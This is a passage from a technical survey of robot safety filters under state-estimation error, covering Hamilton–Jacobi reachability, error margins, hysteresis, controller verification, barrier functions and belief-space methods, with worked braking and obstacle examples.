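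In the two-vehicle simulation, one vehicle pursued the other, and an engine fault halved the fleeing vehicle's turning rate. With the updated value function, the fleeing vehicle began to evade at once and narrowly escaped, whereas with the original function it kept heading for its goal and was hit. But the fault had put the vehicle inside the enlarged backward reachable tube, and it escaped only because the engine recovered in time. Even an instant update cannot restore the safety margin lost to the change. The value function also does not account for such changes in advance, because the condition β̇ = 0 assumes that the parameter will keep its present value.

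Borquez and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the learned sets. They leave to future work changes that a few parameters cannot describe, such as the layout of an unfamiliar building. Networks that replace recomputation altogether, such as Derajić's, take the sensor reading as input.

### Solving from scratch many times a second

In October 2026, Derajić argued for networks on the grounds that solving the full problem for every new view of the surroundings takes too much computation during operation. This is becoming less true for robots with three or four state variables. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, November 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that recomputes the entire backward reachable tube each time. It uses the same kind of grid method as earlier solvers, but they wrote it to keep the data in the processor's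 fast memory and avoid slow operations.

On a workstation, the solver solved a pursuit problem with three variables 112 times a second, using 51 grid points per variable. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels less than 2 cm between solutions at that rate. With 101 points per variable, the rate fell to 9.8 solutions a second. A four-variable problem ran at 61 solutions a second with 31 points per variable, but at only 4.5 with 51 points, and the same robot would travel 44 cm between solutions at the slower rate. On a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough for a robot to carry, the solver produced 35 solutions a second for three variables at 51 points and 19 for four variables at 31 points.

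A full solve does not depend on an earlier solution, so it cannot inherit errors from one or get stuck below the correct value. It also handles new obstacles and newly free space the same way. The filter still uses the old safe set until the next solution arrives, but for a much shorter time.

The grid still grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 31 points per variable, adding a fifth variable would increase the grid from about 0.9 million points to 29 million. Even at that resolution, the points in a room 10 m across are 33 cm apart. For more than four variables, Weekly and Bayen recommend splitting the problem into smaller ones or using learned approximations. Their benchmarks also had simple failure sets, such as a cylinder around another vehicle. Maps built from sensor data are more irregular, and Bajcsy and colleagues found that this can seriously disrupt the computation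 unless the software first converts the map into a smoother function, such as a signed distance. Weekly and Bayen have not yet tested the solver in a working safety filter. They plan to do so and compare it with precomputed and neural value functions as the disturbance changes during a run.

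## Bounding the error in the state estimate

However quickly a robot updates its safe set, the filter must look up V at a state estimate, which is never exactly right. The most direct remedy is to assume a hard limit on the error. If x is the true state and x̂ the estimate, the designer assumes that

|x̂ − x| ≤ ε

at all times. The true state is then one of a set of possible states, namely all those within ε of x̂, and the filter has to keep the robot safe whichever of them is the true one.

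Reachability already assumes that disturbances are bounded, so a hard bound on the estimation error preserves the same kind of guarantee. The robot never collides as long as the error stays within the bound, whereas a probabilistic method allows a small chance of failure. The designer also doesn't have to assume that errors are random or independent. With cameras they often aren't, because a neural network that misjudges the robot's position in a shadow may make the same mistake in every image. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor et al., 2020) models the error of such a network as a fixed but unknown function of the robot's state.

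The price is that the robot always keeps room for errors that may rarely occur, and somebody has to justify the value of ε.

### A margin for the braking robot

Suppose that V changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two states. Mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz. Then

V(x) ≥ V(x̂) − L|x − x̂| ≥ V(x̂) − Lε,

so V(x̂) > Lε implies V(x) > 0. The true state is safe at this moment, although the filter does not know which state it is. The simplest fix is therefore to intervene when V(x̂) falls to Lε instead of zero.

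The braking robot decelerates at 1 m/s² and has an estimated speed of 2 m/s. If the estimates can be wrong by up to 0.3 m in distance and 0.2 m/s in speed, then at worst the robot is 0.3 m closer to the wall than estimated and moving at 2.2 m/s, so it needs 2.42 m to stop. The estimated distance must therefore exceed 2.72 m, compared with 2.00 m if the estimates were exact.

This figure comes from finding the smallest V among the possible states. The Lipschitz margin is easier to compute but larger. With the braking formula's rates of change, 1 and v/a, speeds up to 2.2 m/s give

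L = √(1 + 2.2²) ≈ 2.42.

The combined error is √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36, so Lε is about 0.87 m and the required distance is 2.87 m. Using a single constant for all speeds up to 5 m/s would give a margin of 1.84 m, which the robot would have to keep even when barely moving.

This kind of padding is enough to keep the braking robot safe. While the filter passes the controller's commands through, the margin ensures that the true V is positive. When the filter intervenes, it brakes fully, which is the optimal safe control for every possible state, so the true V does not fall. If the estimate jumps around, the filter may brake and release several times, but the true V cannot drop below zero in either mode.

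### A post in the way

Now take a robot that always moves forward at 1 m/s, as a small aircraft might, and can sidestep at up to 0.5 m/s. Ahead of it is a post that extends 0.4 m to either side of its centre. Let p be the distance to the post and y the robot's sideways offset from the post's centre, positive to the left. The robot reaches the post after p seconds and can move p/2 metres sideways by then, so the best clearance it can achieve is

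V = |y| + p/2 − 0.4.

On the centreline, V is positive when the post is more than 0.8 m away. The optimal safe control steps left from the left half and right from the right half.

Suppose that the estimate of y can be wrong by up to 0.1 m and that p is exact. V changes by 1 m for each metre of y, so the margin Lε is 0.1 m, and on the centreline the filter takes over when the robot is 1 m from the post. A certainty-equivalent filter with no memory steps left whenever the estimate is positive and right whenever it is negative. If the robot is 1 cm left of centre but the estimate puts it 5 cm to the right, the filter steps right. If the error changes sign as the robot crosses the centre, the filter steps back left. Errors of less than 0.1 m can keep the robot switching direction like this until it hits the middle of the post.

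A larger margin does not help. If the filter took over 5 m from the post, it could start flipping between sides there, and the robot would still never get more than 0.1 m from the centreline. Yet a robot on the centreline clears the post by 0.1 m if it picks a side 1 m before the post and keeps to it, moving half a metre sideways. If its starting position is also uncertain by 0.1 m, it must choose a side slightly earlier.

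The same problem arises with any controller that depends only on the current state measurement and sends the vehicle past one side of an obstacle from some places and past the other side from others. In *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance*, Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove that if the vehicle is close to the line dividing those places, some measurement error will keep it close to the line for as long as it stays in the region ahead of the obstacle. The error can be arbitrarily small if the vehicle starts close enough to the line.

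Their proof uses the worst error at each moment, which real sensors may not produce. But de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, produced the same crash in simulation by adding noise of magnitude 0.1 to the position measurement. Their vehicle also moved forward at speed 1, and its controller had learned by trial and error to pass an obstacle on either side. The vehicle passed the obstacle when it started 0.15 to the left or right of the centreline, but hit it when it started on the centreline.

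Both groups solve the problem with hysteresis, meaning that the controller stores which side it has chosen and changes sides only when the estimate is clearly on the other side. De Priester and colleagues train one controller for each side and let the regions where they apply overlap. The overlap has to be wider than the largest expected error so that noise alone cannot trigger a switch. In their simulation, the overlap was at least 0.11 wide, and the vehicle passed the obstacle from the same starting point with the same noise.

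Holding each decision for a fixed time can also work. If the robot in the post example held each decision for more than 0.4 s, it would move more than 0.2 m sideways and leave the strip in which the estimate can have the wrong sign. It would also get closer to the post during that time, so the filter would have to take over earlier.

### One control for every possible state

Even a filter with memory cannot rely on V alone. Suppose the robot is 0.9 m from the post and its estimated offset is zero, so its true offset is between −0.1 and 0.1 m. Every state in this range is safe, since V is at least 0.05 m. If the robot is 0.1 m to the left, it can step left and pass the post at 0.55 m, and if it is 0.1 m to the right, it can step right. But the estimate doesn't show which side the robot is on. If it steps left from 0.1 m on the right, it reaches only 0.35 m and hits the post, and it also hits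 the post if it steps right from 0.1 m on the left.

New measurements may not distinguish the two cases, because an error of −0.1 m in the first and 0.1 m in the second would produce identical estimates all the way to the post. No filter can therefore guarantee safe passage from here, even though V is positive at every possible state.

If V is positive at every possible state, each one has some control that keeps the robot safe. The filter, however, needs a single control that works for all of them, because its choice can depend only on the available information. Estimation error therefore differs from an ordinary disturbance. In the game that defines V, the control responds to the robot's actual state, including the effect of any disturbance so far. Adding the error to w would strengthen the disturbance, but the control would still have perfect information. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025),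 in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, conclude that the value function would have to be reformulated, which they leave to future work. Their method avoids the problem by fixing the controller before the analysis.

### Fixing the controller before the analysis

The method is called RoVer-CoRe. Let π be a given controller that turns a state estimate into a command, and write the estimate as x + e. The robot then moves according to

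ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), w).

The only inputs left are the disturbance and the error. There is no control to choose, so it no longer matters what the control is allowed to know, and the analysis can treat the error as a second adversary. The Hamiltonian contains only a minimum:

H(x, ∇V) = min over w and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), w).

The rest of the calculation is the same as before. V is now the smallest margin that this controller achieves under the worst errors and disturbances, and it can be much smaller than the margin of the best possible controller. For the memoryless filter in the post example, the analysis would mark every state within 0.1 m of the centreline as unsafe, however far away the post was.

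The minimum over e can be hard to find if π is a neural network. Lin and colleagues then compute a box U(x) that contains every command the controller might give at the true state x for any allowed error. Minimising over the whole box gives a lower bound:

H(x, ∇V) ≥ min over w and u in U(x) of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

The box may include commands that the controller would never give, so the calculation can mark safe states as unsafe, but never the reverse. For neural networks, the researchers get the box from α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output.

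Their first test is an aircraft taxiing along a simulated runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading error from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple formula turns these into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 m or more from the centreline. The researchers could find the minimum exactly because the command changes steadily with each estimate, so the worst error is always at one end of its range.

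The error bounds came from a set of test images and were widened step by step to cover more of the observed errors. The starting state, on the centreline, remained verifiably safe over 20 seconds until the bounds covered 99.68% of those errors. At 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, but others with different steering gains were still safe. The analysis also produced the errors that led to failure. A controller that reacted too strongly to the estimated offset overcorrected and steered off the runway. One that reacted too strongly to the estimated heading could let the aircraft drift sideways while the estimates showed it as correctly aligned.

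The 99.68% is a share of test images, not the probability of a safe run. If the camera takes ten images a second and the errors are independent, a 20-second run has 200 images, and 47% of runs would include at least one error outside the bounds. The proof does not cover those runs, although a single such error would rarely send the aircraft off the runway, because the verification allows for the worst permitted error at every moment of the 20 seconds.

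Random testing would take less effort, but it missed many of the unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found for a simulated lunar rover whose position error grows while its headlights are off. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each point on the grid. More runs would hardly have helped, since the results had settled after a tenth of them. Random testing missed these states because the dangerous errors keep pushing the rover in the same direction, and random errors tend to cancel out over a run.

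They also compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, an established tool for verifying systems controlled by neural networks. Both methods analysed the same rover, network and obstacle, with position errors of up to 0.5 m in each direction and heading errors of up to 0.1 rad. NNV's backward reachable tube had 1.9 times the volume of RoVer-CoRe's over a horizon of 0.5 seconds, and 3.2 times over 2.5 seconds. NNV encloses the reachable states in a simple shape at each time step, and the extra volume carries over into the next step. RoVer-CoRe avoids this build-up by solving for V on a grid. It took about half a minute on one graphics processor, compared with about 15 minutes for NNV on 24 processor cores. But the rover has only three state variables, which is few enough for a grid to be practical.

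RoVer-CoRe verifies an existing controller. The researchers can use it to compare many settings of that controller and choose the safest, as they did with the steering gains, but it does not construct a filter that can take over from an arbitrary controller.

### Barrier functions that allow for the error

Control barrier functions lead more directly to a filter, because they give a condition that each command has to meet. Let h be a CBF, positive in the safe set, and let the robot move according to ẋ = f₀(x) + g(x)u. Write A(x) = ∇h · f₀ for the rate at which h changes without control and B(x) = ∇h · g for the effect of the control on that rate. With an uncertain state, Dean and colleagues want one command u such that

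A(x) + B(x)u ≥ −γh(x) for every possible x.

This is the requirement that the post example called for, with a single control for all possible states. It is hard to check directly, so they replace it with a stricter condition at the estimate alone:

A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ε(L_A + γL_h + L_B|u|) ≥ −γh(x̂).

The constants L_A, L_h and L_B limit how fast A, h and B change with the state. The |u| term is needed because the effect of a command also depends on the uncertain state, so a stronger command adds more uncertainty. If h meets this condition throughout the safe set, it is a measurement-robust CBF, and any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the true state safe. The filter selects the permitted command closest to the controller's own by solving a convex optimisation problem, which can be done quickly while the robot is running.

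A permitted command may not exist, however. Dean and colleagues prove that one does if, at every state in the safe set, ε is smaller than at least one of these two quantities:

- |B(x)| / (2L_B), which is large where the control has a strong and predictable effect on h;
- (A(x) + γh(x)) / (2(L_A + γL_h)), which is large where the robot would be safe without any control.

The proof also assumes that the control can be as strong as necessary, but real brakes have limited force. With the same errors as before, γ = 1 per second and h = d − v²/(2a), the braking robot at 2 m/s meets the stricter condition only if its estimated distance is at least 3.59 m. Between 2.72 and 3.59 m, full braking would still stop it in time, but no available command satisfies the filter's condition. A common remedy is to let the filter violate the condition at a high penalty, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that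 the filter may then no longer enforce safety.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway, which has to limit how far and how fast it tips. When they subtracted 0.2 from its measured pitch angle, the Segway left the safe set under an ordinary CBF filter but stayed inside it under the robust filter. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the pitch and position. But the largest error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, just over the assumed bound of 0.2, and they estimated the Lipschitz constants from sampled points. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to this run, though the run does show that the filter can work in practice.

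A CBF must also be smooth, which rules out the V of the post example because it has a kink on the centreline. The designer could use

h = y + p/2 − 0.4

instead, which is the clearance if the robot passes on the left. Stepping left is then right for every possible state, and a margin of 0.1 m is enough, as it was for the braking robot. The choice of h has committed the robot to one side. But h is negative for a robot that is 1 m from the post and half a metre to the right of its centre, although it could pass by driving straight on.

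### A fallback that works on estimates

*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that accounts for the limited brakes. It starts from a fallback controller and a small backup set in which that controller can keep the robot indefinitely. For a vehicle that can stop, this set might contain the states in which it is almost at rest and clear of obstacles. At each step, the filter simulates the fallback controller from the current estimate over the next T seconds. The simulated run must stay safe throughout and end in the backup set, with a margin for the estimation error in both requirements.

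The margin must cover the growth of the error during the simulation, which cannot use measurements that the robot has not yet taken. If the current error is at most δ, a general bound on the error τ seconds later is

δ e^{cτ},

where the constant c depends on how strongly the robot's motion varies with its state and control. With c = 1 per second, an error of 0.1 m could grow to 0.74 m in two seconds. Van Wijk and colleagues concede that this bound may be impractical for some robots. Linear models allow a much tighter one. For the braking robot, an error of 0.3 m in distance and 0.2 m/s in speed grows to 0.7 m after two seconds of braking. The robot may then still be moving at 0.2 m/s and need another 2 cm to stop, which gives the same total of 0.72 m as before.

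The researchers prove that if the estimate starts in the tightened set, a safe control within the motor limits always exists, because the robot can use the fallback. The optimisation that looks for a command closer to the controller's own may still fail, in which case the filter switches to the fallback. The optimisation did not fail in either of their simulations.

Their proof relies on these assumptions:

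- The estimator comes with a valid bound on its error, and the error stays below a fixed limit in the backup set.
- The fallback would keep the robot in the backup set even if it knew the true state but an additional disturbance pushed the robot. The size of this disturbance depends on the estimation error and on how sharply the fallback reacts to changes in the estimate.
- The dynamics model is exact. The researchers left out disturbances such as wind in order to concentrate on the estimation error.

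Under the second assumption, the estimation error does act like an ordinary disturbance, because the fallback is fixed in advance, like the controller in RoVer-CoRe. The fallback must also vary smoothly with the estimate, which excludes the memoryless rule that flips between left and right. A fallback that always steps left qualifies, and the estimation error does not affect its command.

In one simulation, a spacecraft had to keep its rotation rate below a limit. A certainty-equivalent backup filter let the rate exceed the limit, while the new filter kept it below. In the other simulation, a simple vehicle with limited acceleration stayed within its position limits, although the researchers left out one term of the safety condition to simplify the code. Both simulations used an error bound that was valid by design, so they do not show how to obtain one for a real sensor.

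### Where the bound comes from

For some estimators the bound follows from a limit on the sensor noise. Suppose a robot knows its speed exactly and measures its distance from a wall with an error of at most n. If its estimator corrects the estimate at a rate k, the error after t seconds is at most

e₀e^(−kt) + n(1 − e^(−kt)),

where e₀ is the largest possible initial error. With e₀ = 0.3 m, n = 0.02 m and k = 1 per second, the bound falls to about 6 cm after two seconds. Van Wijk and colleagues use a formula of this type for the simple vehicle, so their filter becomes less cautious as measurements accumulate. For the spacecraft, whose motion is nonlinear, they assume that the error bound decays exponentially.

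Networks that estimate the state from images have no such formula. Lin and colleagues read the bound off a test set, which is only reliable if the images during operation resemble the test images. Dean and colleagues derive one from the training data for certain regression methods. If there are m training examples within a distance r of the current state, the error is at most

Cr + σ/√m,

where C and σ depend on the method and on the noise in the training labels. Four times as many examples nearby halve the second term, so the designer can collect more images around the states where the filter tolerates the least error. The bound holds only with high probability, and the researchers point out that machine-learning theory usually deals with average errors, while a safety proof needs a limit at every state.

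A fixed bound must also cover the worst conditions the robot will meet. If a camera is accurate to 5 cm in daylight but only to 50 cm at dusk, a filter with a single ε has to use 50 cm all day. Paudel and Borquez object to fixed margins for this reason, and the margin in their method depends on the estimator's current uncertainty.

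## Computing the safe set over beliefs instead of states

So far, V has been a function of the true state, which the robot doesn't know. This is why V could be positive at every possible state in the post example even though no single command was safe for all of them.

The alternative is to compute V over belief states, which summarise what the measurements so far reveal about the true state. In this version of the game, the control can depend only on the belief, so it cannot use information the robot lacks. The game also models how the belief will change, so V accounts for future uncertainty.

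Suppose the braking robot knows its speed exactly but estimates its distance from the wall with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Then dust blocks its sensor, and wheel slip adds 0.01 m² to the variance every second. At 2 m/s the robot needs two seconds to stop, and by then the standard deviation has grown to 0.17 m. A filter that keeps a margin of three current standard deviations brakes at an estimated 2.30 m and stops at an estimated 0.30 m. That is only 1.7 standard deviations from the wall, so the robot hits it in about 4% of such stops. A filter that uses a value function over beliefs accounts for the growth in uncertainty and brakes at an estimated 2.52 m, which reduces the collision rate to about 0.1%.

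### Sets and distributions as states

The simplest belief state is the set of all states that fit the measurements. Bertsekas and Rhodes posed an early version of the problem of keeping a system inside a given region when the designer knows only the sets that contain the disturbances, the measurement errors and the starting state. Kurzhanski and Varaiya (2006), in *A Comparison Principle for Equations of the Hamilton-Jacobi Type in Set-Membership Filtering*, call the set of possible states the information set. Between measurements, this set moves with the robot and grows because of the disturbance. Each measurement removes the states that don't fit it.

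For instance, the braking robot's belief may place the wall between 3.0 and 3.4 m away. A quarter of a second later, the robot has covered 0.5 m, give or take 5 cm, so the predicted distance is between 2.45 and 2.95 m. A laser reading of 2.8 m with an error of at most 0.2 m puts the distance between 2.6 and 3.0 m. Only distances between 2.6 and 2.95 m fit both the prediction and the reading. A measurement can only rule out states, so a strategy that is safe for the predicted set remains safe after the measurement.

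Kurzhanski and Varaiya describe the information set by a function of the state that is zero or less exactly on that set. They call this function the information state, and it solves a Hamilton–Jacobi equation that runs forwards in time as measurements arrive. The equation is often hard to solve, so for linear systems they bound the set from outside and inside with ellipsoids.

Besides an estimate, the filter needs a control. James and Baras (1996), in *Partially Observed Differential Games, Infinite Dimensional HJI Equations, and Nonlinear H∞ Control*, study games in which the controller sees only measurements. They prove that the optimal control depends on the measurements only through the information state, so the controller can discard the raw readings. The value function solves the same kind of equation as in ordinary reachability, but its argument is a whole function instead of a list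 of numbers, so the equation has infinitely many dimensions.

Similar games arise when probabilities describe the uncertainty. In *Differential games with asymmetric information*, Cardaliaguet (2006) considers two players with different information about a randomly chosen payoff. The paper proves that the game has a value, meaning that the best outcomes the two players can guarantee are equal, and explains how to adapt the result to a random starting position.

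The theory so far doesn't give a robot a safe set it can store on a grid. A corridor divided into 100 cells has about 10³⁰ possible information sets. With probabilities, even two possible states allow infinitely many beliefs. A decision problem with hidden states and noisy observations is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* that checking safety by solving a POMDP exactly is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. They instead enclose the reachable beliefs in a simpler region.

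### Three variables become nine

Gaussian beliefs are more manageable, because a mean and a covariance matrix describe them completely. The covariance matrix contains the variance of each state variable and the covariance of each pair. For n state variables, the mean has n entries and the symmetric covariance matrix has n(n+1)/2 different ones, so the belief has

n + n(n+1)/2 = (n² + 3n)/2

dimensions. Two state variables become 5, three become 9, six become 27 and twelve become 90. With a practical limit of five or six variables, a grid solver can handle beliefs about two unknown variables at most. Even with only ten grid points per variable, the belief over three state variables needs a billion points.

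To work around this, Paudel and Borquez use the neural solver DeepReach instead of a grid, and they include covariances only for variables that the robot has to estimate. Their planar quadrotor has six state variables but has to estimate only its two position coordinates, so the belief has 6 + 3 = 9 dimensions instead of 27.

### Estimation-Aware Reachability

The belief state z in their method consists of the variables x that the robot knows exactly, the estimates x̂ of the others, and the covariance Σ of the estimation error. The known variables follow the robot's ordinary dynamics. The estimate and its covariance follow the equations of an extended Kalman filter, a standard estimator that approximates nonlinear dynamics by their slope at the current estimate:

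dx̂/dt = g(x̂, u) + Ke, with K = ΣCᵀR⁻¹

dΣ/dt = AΣ + ΣAᵀ + Q − ΣCᵀR⁻¹CΣ.

In the first equation, g is the motion the model predicts. The innovation e is the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, and the gain K sets how strongly the estimator corrects for that difference.

The second equation is a Riccati equation. The matrices A and C describe how sensitive the motion and the measurement are to the state. The terms with A describe how motion propagates existing errors, and Q is the uncertainty added by process noise. The last term is the uncertainty removed by measurements, which is small if the sensor noise R is large. For a single variable with A = 0 and C = 1, the equation reduces to dΣ/dt = q − Σ²/r, and the variance settles at √(qr).

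The measured values do not appear in the Riccati equation. For a given path of the estimate, the future uncertainty is therefore predictable, but the path itself depends on measurements that the robot has yet to take. These can do harm: unlike a reading that only removes states from a set, an innovation can move the estimate towards an obstacle. Paudel and Borquez therefore treat the innovation as a second adversary, alongside the physical disturbance w. They choose the innovation rather than the estimation error because the controller can observe it. Since a random innovation has no upper limit, they confine it to a box:

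|eᵢ| ≤ κ√Sᵢᵢ, with S = CΣCᵀ + R.

The constant κ sets how cautious the filter is. It also enlarges the failure set. If l is the signed distance to the obstacles and p̂ the estimated position, the new failure function is

ℓ(z) = l(x, p̂) − κ√λ_max(Σₚₚ).

Here Σₚₚ is the part of the covariance that concerns position, and the square root of its largest eigenvalue λ_max is the standard deviation in the least certain direction. The margin therefore grows and shrinks with the uncertainty. From here on the calculation is ordinary reachability, with z in place of x and the Hamiltonian

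H = max_u min_{w,e} ∇V · F(z, u, w, e),

where F collects the equations of motion for all three parts of z. If the initial uncertainty and the process noise are both zero, the estimator ignores the innovations and the usual value function returns.

The guarantee for the true state is probabilistic. Suppose that, given the belief, the position error is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σₚₚ. If V is positive at time t, the robot is outside the true failure set at that time with probability at least

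P(χ²ₘ ≤ κ²),

where m is the number of position coordinates and χ²ₘ is a sum of m squared standard normal variables. In two dimensions this equals 1 − e^(−κ²/2), which is 86.5% for κ = 2 and 98.9% for κ = 3. In three dimensions, κ = 3 gives only 97.1%.

V is never greater than ℓ, so if V is positive, the estimated position is more than κ√λ_max from the nearest obstacle. With the stated probability, the error lies within an ellipsoid of κ standard deviations, whose longest half-axis is κ√λ_max. An error inside the ellipsoid is therefore too small to put the robot in an obstacle.

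This argument needs only ℓ > 0, so the same probability applies to any filter that keeps the estimate this far from the obstacles. The value function keeps the estimate at that distance as long as the innovations stay in the box. The bound is conservative because it counts large errors in every direction. Near a flat wall, only errors towards the wall matter, and at κ = 3 the chance that the robot is in the wall is about 0.1%, compared with the bound's 1.1%.

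### Three simulations

Paudel and Borquez compared their filter with a certainty-equivalent filter, two fixed margins and a belief CBF, which is a barrier function over the same kind of belief. The steady-state margin is κ times the standard deviation at which the uncertainty settles. The maximum margin uses the largest uncertainty in the range they considered. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision. The ranges for Air3D cover three levels of initial uncertainty.

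| Filter | Quadrotor, κ = 2 | Quadrotor, κ = 3 | Dubins car, κ = 3 | Air3D, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 25.4–31.4% |
| Certainty-equivalent | 70.8% | 70.8% | 61.3% | 24.3–30.4% |
| Steady-state margin | 4.20% | 0.20% | 0.15% | 7.1–10.7% |
| Maximum margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.1–7.2% |
| Belief CBF | 16.7% | 2.50% | 1.20% | 3.8–7.7% |
| Estimation-aware | 1.55% | 0% | 0% | 0.1–2.5% |

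The quadrotor had to fly past a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m 2,000 times with each safety filter, in the worst permitted wind. Its estimator was an H∞ filter, which limits the worst-case error instead of the average one and supplies a bound on the covariance. The certainty-equivalent filter intervened when the quadrotor was 0.78 m from the obstacle's centre, which was usually too late. The estimation-aware filter intervened at 1.22 m for κ = 2 and at 1.41 m for κ = 3.

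The uncertainty stayed constant in every quadrotor run, because each run started at the steady-state value and in this model uncertainty doesn't depend on the flight path or the measurements. The steady-state margin therefore enlarged the obstacle by the same amount as the estimation-aware filter did, so the drop from 4.20% to 1.55% came from planning for the innovations. The study did not test how the filter adapts to changing uncertainty. The maximum margin, a larger fixed margin, did nearly as well as the estimation-aware filter. At κ = 2 it also prevented every collision, with a mean clearance of 0.52 m compared with 0.49 m for the estimation-aware filter at κ = 3, but it altered the controller's commands about 18% more.

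In the Dubins car study, the uncertainty did change. A Dubins car moves at constant speed and can only steer. This one measured its position from a radio-like beacon, with noise that grew with distance, and never measured its heading. It started near the beacon and had to pass an obstacle to reach a goal farther away. The estimation-aware margin could range from about 0.3 m near the beacon to 1.2 m at the far corner of the area. The estimation-aware filter intervened in 29% of time steps and the maximum-margin filter in 49%, and neither allowed a collision.

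The steady-state margin allowed three collisions in 2,000 runs and corrected the steering by 19% less in total than the estimation-aware filter. Three collisions are too few to show which filter is safer, since a filter with none in 2,000 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to 0.19%. But the researchers set this margin to the uncertainty at the obstacle, so they had to know how far the obstacle was from the beacon. With obstacles at several distances, a single margin would be too small for some or too large for others.

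Air3D is a standard pursuit problem. The evader has to stay at least 0.25 m from a pursuer whose relative heading it knows and whose relative position it estimates, so the belief has six dimensions. Paudel and Borquez deliberately made the noise so large that the standard deviation of each position coordinate settles at 0.22 m, almost the collision distance. They simulated 7,500 runs for each filter at each initial uncertainty. The fixed margins failed more often here because corrections to the estimate used them up during the encounter, even when the evader steered as well as it could.

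Collision rates were lowest when the initial uncertainty was highest, because those runs started further from the pursuer. Each run started 0.3 m outside the estimation-aware filter's unsafe set, which is larger when the uncertainty is high.

In Air3D, the estimation-aware filter achieved safety but intervened in 91–100% of runs, even though the evader would have escaped in about 70% of them without any filter. The maximum margin intervened in 53–86% of runs.

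### What the 98.9% depends on

The theorem assumes a consistent estimator, meaning one whose reported covariance is the true covariance of its errors. If the true standard deviation is twice the reported one, a margin of three reported standard deviations covers only one and a half true ones, and the guarantee in two dimensions falls from 98.9% to 67.5%. The theorem also holds for an upper bound on the covariance, so overstating the uncertainty doesn't invalidate the guarantee. An extended Kalman filter linearises the dynamics, so for a nonlinear robot its reported covariance and the Gaussian shape of the errors are only approximate.

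Paudel and Borquez acknowledge that real innovations can leave the box. The model leaves out short bursts that sometimes happen, but it also allows long, steady pushes that practically never do. At the steady state in Air3D, the adversary can push each coordinate of the estimate at up to 0.95 m/s, faster than either vehicle moves. In a tenth of a second it can shift the estimate by only 0.09 m, while a three-standard-deviation burst of real innovations shifts it by 0.21 m. In one second the adversary can shift it by 0.95 m, whereas random innovations shift it with a standard deviation of only 0.22 m because they largely cancel.

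The value functions also come from neural networks. Paudel and Borquez checked one of them against a grid solver on the part of the Air3D problem where the uncertainty is equal in all directions. A grid solver can handle this part because it has only four variables. The network marked between 3.9% and 8.5% of the unsafe region as safe. To allow for such errors, the filters intervened at V = 0.05 instead of zero. There was no comparable check for the nine-dimensional beliefs of the quadrotor and the car. All the networks used a one-second horizon, while the runs lasted between five and eight seconds.

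### Barrier functions over beliefs

Belief CBFs avoid solving a game in many dimensions. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, start from the largest acceptable probability δ of being beyond a flat boundary. For the braking robot with a known speed and an estimated distance d̂ from the wall, their barrier function is

h(d̂, σ) = d̂ − cσ,

where σ is the standard deviation towards the wall and c depends on δ. It is 1.28 for a risk of 10% and 2.33 for a risk of 1%. The barrier function is zero exactly where the probability of being in the wall equals δ, so it has none of the slack that comes from counting errors in every direction.

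(As it stands, this function ignores braking distance. For vehicles that control their acceleration rather than their speed, the researchers use a second-order condition that also limits how fast h may approach zero.)

The filter then applies the usual CBF condition to the motion of the belief. Because it needs the gradient only at the current belief, it can run up to a thousand times a second. Vahs and colleagues tested it on a small quadrotor exposed to wind and noisy position measurements. As with other CBFs, there may be no available command that satisfies the condition.

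Real sensors deliver measurements at discrete times, which creates a further difficulty. Between measurements, the mean follows the robot's dynamics and the covariance follows the Riccati equation without its last term. When a measurement arrives, both jump. Vahs and colleagues can compute beforehand how the jump in the mean is distributed but not what the jump will be, and no command can act fast enough to cancel it.

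These problems occurred when Paudel and Borquez ran a belief CBF on the Dubins car. Measurement updates pushed the belief out of its safe set in 78% of runs. In 13% of time steps, no steering command satisfied the condition, typically when the car was heading straight for the centre of the obstacle and a small turn either way made no immediate difference. Paudel and Borquez assumed in their condition that the innovation was zero, and they chose the barrier function and its settings themselves, so a version tuned by the method's inventors might do better.

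The same approach can cover uncertainty about the surroundings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, assume that the robot knows its own state but not how many moving objects are nearby or where they are. Their estimator represents the objects by thousands of weighted particles. Adding up the weights inside the failure set gives the expected number Λ of objects there. Under their model, the probability that the failure set contains no objects is e^(−Λ), so keeping the risk to at most 5% requires Λ to be at most 0.051.

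To leave room for jumps, the filter enforces a stricter limit between measurements. If that limit is a 1% risk, the risk stays below 5% as long as a measurement adds no more than 0.041 to Λ. An object that comes into view close to the robot can add far more, and the filter can't prevent this. The risk must also return below 1% before the next measurement, which Han and colleagues leave to future work. In three simulated settings with moving obstacles, their robot collided in at most 1% of runs, while a robot whose filter ignored the obstacles' motion collided in 19% to 64%. They also tested the method on an underwater robot with sonar.

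### From one instant to a whole run

All these guarantees are pointwise. At κ = 3 in two dimensions, a pointwise guarantee limits the probability of being in an obstacle to 1.1% at each instant. The probability of hitting an obstacle at some time during the run can be much higher, and limiting it would require a trajectory-level guarantee.

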